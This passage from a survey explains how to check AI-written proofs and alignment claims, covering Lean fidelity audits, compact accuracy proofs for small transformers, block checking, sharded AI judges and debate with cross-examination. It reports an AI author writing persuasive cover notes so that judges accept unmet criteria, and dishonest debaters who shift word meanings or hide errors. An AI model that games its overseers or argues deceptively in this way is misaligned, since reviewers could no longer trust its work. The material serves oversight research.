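*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) uses this idea in Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. Theo first removes the comments from the Lean code, since they might reveal the intended meaning. One agent then turns the bare code back into words, and the system compares the result with the original claim. Theo also compares the code with the claim directly, and runs both comparisons on different models. A final agent reviews every reported difference, and Theo rejects the translation if even one is a genuine error.

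Theo tests new definitions by trying to prove familiar facts about them. Suppose an AI system defined "even" as "divisible by 4". It could still prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it could not prove that 2 is even, and that failure would expose the mistake. The test catches a wrong definition only if at least one of the chosen facts can't be proved from it.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues applied Theo to seven research papers, including two of OpenAI's manuscripts. Human experts confirmed that the Lean versions captured the original proof strategies, and Theo found a gap in one published proof. Seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a system can be designed to follow the written argument rather than produce any proof that Lean accepts. For five of the papers, Theo entered results from earlier work as axioms instead of proving them, so a reader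 has to check that each axiom matches the earlier result.

Eigner and colleagues propose a broader fidelity audit. It first records the claim in the author's own words, along with its assumptions and any ambiguous readings. After that, the AI system may not replace the claim with an easier one, add hidden assumptions or repair the author's argument without a person's approval. The auditor sees only the claim, the source and the finished code, so the reasoning of whoever wrote the code can't influence the audit. The auditor translates the code back into words, looks for traps such as Lean's default value for an empty set, and records every mismatch.

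The auditor also changes one assumption or number at a time and reruns the check. In the claim about the cubic, for example, the auditor could delete the condition that x is at least −1. The claim is then false, because the expression equals −9 at x = −2. If Lean still accepts the proof, the formal theorem must differ from the written claim. Some theorems remain true without one of their assumptions, so a check that still passes is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is a mistake.

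The audit assigns each claim one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. The verdict depends on which claim the author wanted to check. The two mismatches would suggest "proof changed" for the main Navier–Stokes theorem, while the extra derivative would suggest "statement changed" for Lemma 8.6 on its own. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many errors the audit catches or how much human time it takes, and they did not run it on their own worked example. In their current software, the same AI system writes the formal versions and audits them, so it may repeat its own misreading.

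### How much a person still has to read

Even with these aids, somebody has to read the formal theorem and the definitions behind it. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds which parts of a Lean project could affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. The tool starts with the theorem's statement and collects every definition mentioned there, then everything those definitions depend on, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only in proofs, because Lean checks those, but keeps the contents of definitions, because a mistake there can change what the theorem means. It also keeps any axioms the project adds, and it assumes that Mathlib's definitions are correct.

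The savings vary widely between projects:

| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to read | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 | 99.7% |
| A technical step towards Carleson's theorem | 1,193 | 105 | 91.2% |
| A lemma about a digital signature scheme | 33 | 22 | 33.3% |
| A result about random oracles in the same scheme | 9 | 8 | 11.1% |

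In the project on the prime number theorem, the reduction was at least 99 per cent for each of the eight main theorems. Mathlib already defines the concepts they use, so almost everything in the project is proof. The project on digital signatures consists largely of new definitions, and the average reduction was only 27.3 per cent.

The percentage removed doesn't show how much is left to check, because the projects differ in size. A 91.2 per cent reduction still leaves 105 items for the step towards Carleson's theorem, while a 33.3 per cent reduction leaves only 22 for the lemma about signatures. Yanahama and Sannai also caution that they counted items and did not measure how long people took to read them.

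The tool helps only with statement fidelity. It would remove Lemma 8.6 and the pressure bound from the reading list because both are steps within the Navier–Stokes proof. That makes sense for a reader who wants to know whether the main theorem is true, but it would hide every mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues reported.

Alignment theory would probably resemble the signature project more than the prime number theorem, because proofs about AI systems have to define debaters, judges and honest behaviour, just as security proofs in cryptography have to define an attacker and what it can do. In the Lean proof about debate, a reader can skip only one of the seven files. The definitions also take more judgement to read than the definition of a prime number, since alignment researchers may disagree about whether a formal definition of honesty captures what people want from an AI system.

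A shared library of definitions would reduce this work over time, but it would need especially careful review. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate every result that depends on it.

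## A proved accuracy bound for a small neural network

The debate theorem applies to any debaters that follow the protocol, so a developer can't use it to learn how a particular trained network behaves. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study particular networks, trying to work out from a network's weights (the numbers set by training) what procedure it carries out. Their explanations are hard to check because an explanation can fit every example a researcher looked at and still fail on others. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing an explanation by using it to prove how often the network is right. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof. This was an early result about very small networks, and several groups have since tried to extend it.

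### Running every input

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each number is between 0 and 63. Each network has a single layer, which uses attention to give each input number a weight and average information about the numbers according to those weights.

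The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. There are 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and doesn't explain how the network gets its answers. It is also infeasible for longer inputs. At input length K = 20, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

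### Using an explanation to skip inputs

The weights show that the networks use a simple method. Raising an input number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and each network copies the numbers that get the most attention to its output. Given 40, 39, 12 and 7, a network puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 40, 23 per cent on 39 and almost none on the others.

A proof can use this structure to skip most inputs. Because attention takes an average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than repeating the most harmful one would. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 31, 20. The proof considers sequences made from these numbers that keep 50 as the largest and 20 as the last, and use at most one other number, such as 50, 12, 12, 20. If the network is right on all of those, it must be right on the original. The proof treats the last number separately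 because the network gives its answer at that position. It therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and assumes the worst-case order for each.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, this minimum is never higher than the true accuracy. A reader checks the argument once and only has to rerun the program for each new network.

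If the argument is sound, a wrong explanation produces a low guarantee rather than a false one, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. People could therefore accept an explanation from an AI system they don't trust, much as they can accept a Lean proof from one. But Gross and colleagues present the argument as ordinary written mathematics, with some proofs only sketched, so it takes more human checking than a Lean proof would.

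### Proof length and tightness

Gross and colleagues compare proofs by length, the number of operations the program needs, and tightness, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. An empty proof requires no operations but guarantees only an accuracy of at least zero, while the brute-force proof is perfectly tight and extremely long. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee for the same length, because the program needs fewer worst-case assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on judging interpretability work, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

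| Proof for K = 4 | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore which quantities vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy as the other. To see why, suppose that one part of a network adds between 0 and 10 points to a wrong answer's score, and another part always subtracts almost the same amount, so the total is always close to zero. A proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for the first adding 10 while the second subtracts nothing, but a proof that uses the connection between them can rule that case out.

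Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, although 100 of them were variants of one approach. Shorter proofs generally relied on more of the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fitted the explanation more closely got tighter guarantees, but even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation. This is modest evidence from one simple task.

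The approach did work on longer inputs. On 604 further networks, the three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1 per cent for K = 5, 91.4 per cent for K = 10 and 88.4 per cent for K = 20.

These guarantees are still too loose for many safety questions. With K = 4, a guarantee of 95.31 per cent leaves about 790,000 inputs uncovered, although an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Testing a few thousand random inputs would give a closer estimate of the accuracy. A proof is more useful for ruling out rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave on one input in a million, but the accuracy guarantee alone would have to exceed 99.9999 per cent to rule that out.

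### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In their networks, attention depends mainly on the product of four matrices (grids of numbers). Nearly all of this product reflects one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, and the rest looks like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85. Raising an input number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless.

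However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which takes too much computation for a very short proof. If the program instead measures the noise in each matrix separately and assumes that it combines in the worst possible way, the limit rises to about 43. The proof then can't rule out that the network pays more attention to a 44 than to a 50. A method that needs less computation gives a limit of 97, and proofs that use it guarantee an average accuracy of only 31.6 per cent. Another quick method gives 2,732, far more than the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

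Noise in four matrices is very unlikely to line up so badly, but a proof has to rule it out. The problem gets worse in deeper networks, where each layer can amplify errors from the previous layer. If each of 12 layers could double an error, a proof would have to allow for an initial error of 0.01 growing to about 41.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. That might work for larger networks, but it would give up the certainty that a proof provides, which matters especially if someone could search for unusual inputs.

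### Larger networks

The original networks lacked multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are a large part of most language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. This let them put an upper bound on the approximation's error without running the network on every input. The same pattern appeared in 150 other networks.

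*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two explanations of networks trained on group operations, which generalize addition. One explanation led to useful accuracy guarantees for most of the networks. The other had gaps that made it hard to turn into a short proof. Results like this would make the technique valuable to a reviewer, because both explanations could look plausible on paper.

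People had to write all these proofs by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks activity across many layers into separate features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave a useful bound on the error within a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything useful about the whole model.

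Other researchers have tried to prove more limited claims. Interpretability researchers often study a simpler substitute for part of a model, and their conclusions depend on how well the substitute matches that part. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the substitute's features for a one-sentence request concern growing a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase that keeps the meaning, the features concern workplace culture instead, so a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

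Ladner and Althoff proved limits on the mismatch at individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for inputs close to a given sentence. The mismatch grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger mismatches there, so loose proofs don't explain the growth. Their verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they estimated from examples which values reach each layer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise prove statements about attention only for small changes to a given input. None of this work gives a useful accuracy guarantee for a whole language model, and leading models are far larger than the ones in these experiments.

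### Honesty and the physical world

Even a method that worked on large models would need a precise statement to prove. Honesty has no exact definition, unlike finding the largest number, so statement fidelity is a problem here too. A definition would have to specify both what counts as honest and how to identify a network's beliefs from its weights.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that human values can supply a fixed definition. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour only partly reveals it, and AI systems may change it. He accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as allowing an agent to take only approved actions.

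A definition of harm also depends on facts outside the network. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a medicine binds to a protein. This seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. The network hasn't changed, so a proof about its weights alone could not show that the same help had become dangerous.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making these assumptions explicit. Their approach combines a world model of the system's possible effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. They argue that nobody has to model the whole world, because the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's use require. They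 add that, where feasible, the model should allow for more possible effects than will occur.

A safety proof for a factory robot can assume that a worker might move in any direction at up to a certain speed, and require the robot to stop whenever the two could collide, so it doesn't have to predict where the worker will walk. The guarantee fails if the assumed speed is too low, and the robot will hardly ever move if it is much too high. Großmann objects that every such guarantee depends on its world model and specification, and that an accurate model is a lot to assume in an open, changing environment. That objection is much stronger for a general-purpose AI adviser than for the robot, because nobody has a comparable limit on how advice might affect people.

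*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still includes guaranteed safety among its research directions, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". It also lists turning what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, so that they don't have to prove anything about the network itself. It notes that a physicist could program a rule for steering a rocket, but could not write down how they recognize their own mother. This approach may therefore miss many of the abilities people use neural networks for.

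### What complexity theory rules out

Computer scientists have also proved that checking networks is hard in general. Many networks consist of neurons that either pass on a signal or output zero. If we fix which neurons are active, a standard method can quickly find out whether some input breaks a given rule, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that violations are easy to check because someone who has found one can point to the right pattern. No known method finds violations quickly in every case.

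Proving that there are no violations may be harder. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that deciding whether a sufficiently flexible system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that for some cases of such problems, even the shortest proof is extremely long. If so, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, however well anyone understands them.

The limit is stricter for arbitrary programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a universal verifier, which would decide whether any program meets a given standard of alignment. Suppose a program runs a second program and, once that finishes, does something harmful. If doing nothing counts as safe, the first program is safe only if the second never stops. A universal verifier would therefore have to solve the halting problem,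 which no program can do.

The difficulty of verification doesn't imply Yao's conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. Particular cases may still be easy to check, as with the undecidability result about translation. Großmann accepts this despite his doubts about alignment guarantees.

Nobody can test every possible input to the small networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, but researchers used an explanation of how these networks work to prove a partial guarantee in minutes. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a substitute for one layer of GPT-2 this way, the proved limit on its mismatch with the original layer fell by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that a slight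 change in the input would not push the feature out of the top 20.

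## Long proofs split into separately checked blocks

Many research proofs have no Lean version because Lean's libraries lack the concepts they need, and experts can take months or years to add them. Lean proofs are easy to check partly because each lemma states everything it assumes, so a checker can look at one lemma without keeping the whole argument in mind. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure but uses ordinary mathematical English. An AI model divides a proof into blocks and then checks each block in a separate call. This doesn't guarantee correctness as Lean does, but it works on mathematics that no library covers.

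### Amplification and factored cognition

The hope of checking hard work in small pieces is older than AI-written proofs. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, a way to train an AI system on questions too hard for a person to judge. A person splits a question into easier ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it on even harder questions.

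Amplification requires hard questions to be split into parts that someone can handle without knowing the rest. The research organisation Ought named this idea factored cognition and tested it on people. In autumn 2018 it had programmers work on a problem for ten minutes each and then pass their code and notes to someone new. They solved some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what others had tried.

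Ought (2020) later ran an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews that is closer to refereeing. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the subclaims. Judges who hadn't read the review then each rated one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

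The procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, while judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the ratings, and with another reasonable set of cut-offs, only about 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Different judges also gave very different ratings to the same step. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, commented on Owain_Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results were not very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

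### Modules

Barkallah and colleagues define a module as a set of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion from those premises, all in ordinary language. The earlier proof that 6 divides n³ − n could become three modules:

- A: n(n + 1) is even, because one of two consecutive numbers is even.
- B: 6 divides 3n(n + 1), by A.
- C: 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, by induction, using B.

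Two structures connect the modules. The first is a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion its proof uses, so here C points to B and B points to A. The graph must not contain a loop, because two lemmas could then rely on each other and neither would be proved. The second structure records inherited assumptions. If C opens with "let n be a natural number", A and B can sit inside C and use that assumption without repeating it. Each module has at most one parent, the module that directly contains it, so it cannot inherit two conflicting meanings of n.

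Whoever checks B sees the inherited assumption, B's text and the statement of A, but not the proof of A. They take A as true and check whether the conditions for using it hold and whether B follows.

The amount of text to read for one check therefore doesn't have to grow with the proof. Suppose each module fits on a page, uses at most three others and inherits from at most two levels above it. One check then takes at most six pages. A proof with 1,000 modules needs 100 times as many checks as a proof with 10, but each check still takes at most six pages. In the general theorem, every conclusion, set of premises and proof has at most L characters, and inheritance goes at most D levels deep. One check then needs at most a constant times L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules there are.

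This matters because language models tend to make more mistakes on longer inputs. The theorem assumes the proof is already divided well, and doesn't show that a model will judge a short text correctly. On competition proofs, at least, the blocks stayed about the same size as the proofs got longer.

### From a written proof to a verdict

The model first translates the proof into modules, with instructions not to repair anything. If the author states a step without justifying it, the model must leave it unjustified. A check then compares the modules with the original and sends back any that differ in meaning. Unlike in the usual translation into Lean, revision stops when the modules match the original, so an error is more likely to remain in them for the next step to find.

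One AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages can be far apart in a long solution, but the block for the lemma put the earlier result next to the proof that misused it, and the checker rejected the step.

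The more blocks a correct proof has, the more likely the checker is to reject at least one by mistake. Suppose a correct proof has 40 blocks and the checker wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct blocks, independently of each other. All 40 pass with probability 0.98⁴⁰, about 45 per cent, so the checker flags about 55 per cent of such proofs. To reduce that to 5 per cent, it could wrongly reject only about one correct block in 800.

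The method therefore has a calibration step, in which the model looks at the original proof, the modules and the list of objections, and decides which objections describe real errors. Some will only point to typos, and others will arise because the translation left out a sentence. If calibration removed nine in ten of the false alarms in the example, the method would flag only about 8 per cent of correct proofs. Calibration can also remove a genuine objection. In the hardest test, the model could dismiss an objection only by quoting the passage of the original that supplied what was supposedly missing.

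Finally, the method repeats the whole process several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Without calibration, eight runs with independent false alarms at the same 2 per cent rate would flag almost every correct 40-block proof.

### How many errors it finds

Barkallah and colleagues compared block checking with the usual method, in which a model reads the whole proof once and lists its errors. They measured recall, the share of real errors that were found, and precision, the share of reported errors that were real.

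The first test set contains 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, with every step marked right or wrong. After eight runs, both methods found around 90 per cent of the wrong steps, but block checking wrongly flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps. When the task was only to say whether a proof contained any error, block checking had much better recall but not consistently better precision.

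The second set contains 100 mathematics preprints with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Block checking found more of these errors with fewer false alarms, but both methods still missed roughly 40 per cent after eight runs. Both also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Some of those may be real, because authors don't announce every mistake, so the measured precision is a lower bound. A report counted as correct if it named the right lemma, even if it gave the wrong reason.

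The third set has 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees found 24 errors. A report counted as correct only if it identified the actual mistake. In a single run, block checking had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the single-pass judge. The difference in recall amounts to about three of the 24 errors. Another AI model compared the reports with the referees' findings, and when the researchers reread eight reports it had counted as correct, they disagreed with it on two. The set leaves out proofs on which the referees disagreed, so it provides little evidence about cases where experts can't settle whether an argument works.

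One run costs about 17 cents for a competition proof and 97 cents for a preprint, roughly nine to ten times as much as a single-pass judge. That is still far less than a referee's time costs, but anyone who wants to act on the reports has to sort the real errors from the rest.

Removing parts of the method showed which ones helped on the competition proofs. Without calibration, block checking did worse than the single-pass judge. Rewriting the proof into modules but checking it all at once did better than that judge but worse than the full method, so the rewriting helps by itself. Removing the comparison between the modules and the original reduced accuracy only slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. When the model instead checked each step of the original solution separately, with the whole solution in view, it needed about 56 calls to match the recall that the single-pass judge got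 from one. Many small checks are evidently not enough without first working out what each step assumes.

### Three conditions for splitting to help

Splitting a claim makes it easier to check reliably if:

1. each part is easier to judge than the whole,
2. the parts together imply the whole, and
3. the checkers don't share the same errors.

The film reviews contain failures of the first two. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds convincing in isolation. Anyone who read the whole review would learn that they are immature adults, but the evidence was spread over too many sentences for a short quotation to convey, so the subclaim was harder to judge without the rest of the review.

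In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both could be true even though the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political message. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to establish the claim. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is missing. Ought analysed nine trees in which judges accepted a false claim, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

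In mathematics, a computer can check the second condition. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a theorem into smaller claims and accepts the division only after Lean has verified that those claims imply the theorem. The system then works on proving them. It completed the first Lean proofs of three of OpenAI's October results in theoretical computer science, the hardest of which took about a hundred intermediate claims. Lean's check does not show that the claims match the written argument, so argument fidelity remains a separate question. In block checking, an AI model also has to judge whether the lemmas imply the theorem, because the proof of that step is another block.

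The third condition determines how much a second checker helps. Two checkers that each miss a third of errors will together miss only a ninth if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same errors. On the research problems, one run of block checking found 66 per cent of errors. A second independent run would have raised that to about 88 per cent, but repeated runs raised it only to 71 per cent. The single-pass judge gained almost nothing from repetition. The repeated runs of block checking also shared one translation, so none of them could catch an error that the translation had removed.

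### Splitting a claim about honesty

All this evidence about blocks comes from mathematics, though Barkallah and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to empirical science. Consider the claim "this training method makes the model more honest", with invented results. Researchers train one copy of a model with the method and one without. They then ask each copy 1,000 randomly chosen questions that put it under pressure to lie, for instance by mentioning that a truthful answer will lose a sale. The ordinary copy answers falsely 30 per cent of the time and the other copy 18 per cent. The claim splits into five parts:

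| Part | Subclaim | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The two copies differ only in the training method | Read the code and rerun it | Very little |
| Data | No test question was in the training data, and the answer key is right | Search the data and verify a sample of answers | Whether a reworded question counts as the same one |
| Statistics | The difference is too large to be chance | Recalculate it and repeat the training | Whether the researchers left out unfavourable runs |
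| Measurement | Fewer false answers on this test means less lying | Ask the same questions without the pressure | What counts as a lie, and what the model believed |
| Behaviour outside the test | The improvement carries over to real use | Try other tasks and longer conversations | How far any test resembles situations nobody tried |

The first three parts are mostly clear-cut. For the statistics, a checker can confirm that the fall of 12 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16 points, but this interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Training the same model again with different random numbers might give 25 per cent instead of 18, so the checker should also ask for several training runs.

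The measurement part remains imprecise, although splitting it further helps. The rate of false answers might have fallen because the model learned more facts, or because it now answers "I'm not sure" to every difficult question. If it answers a question correctly without pressure and falsely with pressure, ignorance is a poor explanation, and anyone can count such cases. But the count leaves out cases where a model misleads people with true statements, and whether those are dishonest depends on what "dishonest" means.

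Behaviour outside the test is hardly easier to judge than the original claim, so it fails the first condition. More tests would help with the situations they cover, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model behaves the same way when it has more to gain from lying or can detect that nobody is checking.

The second condition is also easy to miss here. The experiment counts false answers, but the conclusion is about honesty. If the method teaches the model to leave out awkward facts, all the subclaims about false answers can be true and the conclusion still wrong. The olympiad lemma had the same problem, where a proof of one statement was used to support a stronger one. A sixth subclaim about omissions would close the gap, but a reviewer has to notice the gap first.

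As for the third condition, suppose one AI model writes the questions, grades the answers and reviews the measurement. If it doesn't count a misleading half-truth as a lie, it will make the same mistake at all three stages. Separately, to judge safety overall, reviewers need a way to combine uncertain findings whose errors are related.

Splitting the claim is still worthwhile. Programmers and statisticians can check three of the parts, so the few people qualified to judge what the test shows can concentrate on the other two.

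### Sharing a checklist among judges

The crisp parts of such a study could produce a hundred items to check. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (August 2026), Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi tested whether one AI judge should check them all at once. Sharding means dividing the checklist into groups and giving each group to a separate call of the same model. Every call sees all the evidence, unlike the judges of film reviews, so no call misses something because the relevant context went to another.

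The study compared sharding with a single call and with a single call that had a larger budget for its answer. It measured agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Work under review | Judge | One call | One call, larger budget | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to replicate AI research, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
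| Legal documents, full list of criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

Akinwande and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a call has budget b and n criteria to judge, the chance that it catches a particular failure is

ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

where ρ is how visible the failure is in the evidence, g rises with the budget per criterion, and h falls once there are more criteria than the judge can attend to. Giving one call a larger budget raises only g, while sharding also raises h.

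In the replication test, the single judge had a smaller budget than the panel, although the paper describes the two as equal. Its answer could be at most 8,000 tokens (word fragments) long, while each of the panel's 116 separate calls could use 1,500. A test on lists of multiplications did match the budgets, at 64 tokens per item. Agreement fell from 0.819 with 8 items per call to 0.488 with 32, which supports the paper's explanation. On similar lists, though, a single judge with a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step made no mistakes.

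The best group size depends on the judge. The 22 clinical questions did not overload the stronger models, so sharding did not help them. On the replication task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with 32 criteria per call and 0.73 with one, and the larger groups needed about a twenty-third as much input. Sharding also made little difference when the judge could check each item by reading it directly, as with up to 64 separate software patches.

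Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting individual criteria into smaller checks, which is closer to Christiano's original idea. On average this gave no benefit or made the judge less accurate, but it helped on one set of criteria that divided naturally into checkable parts, which is consistent with the first condition. Sharding would therefore probably help with a long checklist for the honesty study, but the question of what the test measures would remain one hard item on it.

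Sharding can also protect against an author who tries to get bad work accepted. In one test, an AI system wrote eight cover notes for the same work, each arguing that the work met every criterion, and submitted the one that won the most approvals. For one replication attempt, this led a single judge to accept 30 per cent of the unmet criteria, up from 8 per cent. With sharding, the share was 4 per cent. The overloaded judge apparently relied on the note for criteria it didn't examine.

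Judges find it harder to resist a note that argues well on each criterion. On the legal documents, such notes got a single judge to accept 51 per cent of unmet criteria, and sharding reduced this only to 40 per cent. Adding an AI opponent that argued against each criterion reduced it to 16 per cent. When the author could then rewrite the note over five rounds, targeting whatever the judges had rejected, the sharded judges accepted 55 per cent of the unmet criteria at least once, compared with 39 per cent with the opponent. The opponent's arguments also led the judges to reject 24 to 31 per cent of the criteria that the work had met.

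## Cross-examination in debates, and errors that neither side can locate

A debater can do little to help the judge if the other side keeps changing what its claims mean. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 when it tested the original debate proposal with people in place of AI systems. The team added cross-examination to address this, but then found a harder problem that it could not solve. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

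### Debates about physics problems

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that confuse most people. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It doesn't, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) Two people who understood the problem acted as debaters. One defended the right answer and never lied, while the other defended a wrong answer with any argument that might persuade the judges, honest or not. The team wanted judges who reasoned well but didn't know much physics, so it accepted only people who made no mistakes on a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Its goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

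Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. The team therefore fixed the structure so that each round was about one disputed subclaim from the round before, which forced the debate to narrow as the original proposal intended. The judge decided only who won the last round.

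The rules also reward accurate probabilities rather than wins. Suppose the honest estimate for a subclaim is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. The dishonest debater will look slightly better whenever the subclaim turns out true, which is 98 per cent of the time, so debaters trained only to win would learn to exaggerate.

### Changing what a word means

The new structure made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose the debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The subclaims are that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and that two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the first, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. The debater has changed the meaning of "between" so that 5 counts twice, but a judge who looks at only one subclaim won't notice,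 because each answer sounds reasonable.

Cross-examination prevents this, because the opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know which subclaim the debate has moved on to. Here the opponent might ask, "Does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" If the copy answers, "No, I mean greater than 5 and at most 10," the opponent attacks the second subclaim, because only 7 is left. If the copy answers, "Yes, and 'between 0 and 5' includes it too," the opponent accepts both subclaims and attacks the step that adds them up. If the copy says no and the debater later says yes, the opponent shows the judge both answers.

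The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it. Human debaters can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the opponent, they could instead go back to where the term first came up and replay the debate from there.

The same trick appeared in the physics debates. A debater argued that a tub overflows when air escapes from a floating iceberg, because "the iceberg" then displaces more water. That is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, which sinks lower. But the tub overflows only if the ice and the trapped air together displace more water, and they don't. A word such as "honest" is even easier to use ambiguously than "the iceberg".

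In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination lets a judge settle claims whose full proof would be exponentially long, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The team worried that cross-examination could make training unstable, because a debater gains from answers that its own copies can agree on but its opponent can't predict, and that game may have no stable solution.

### An error that neither side can find

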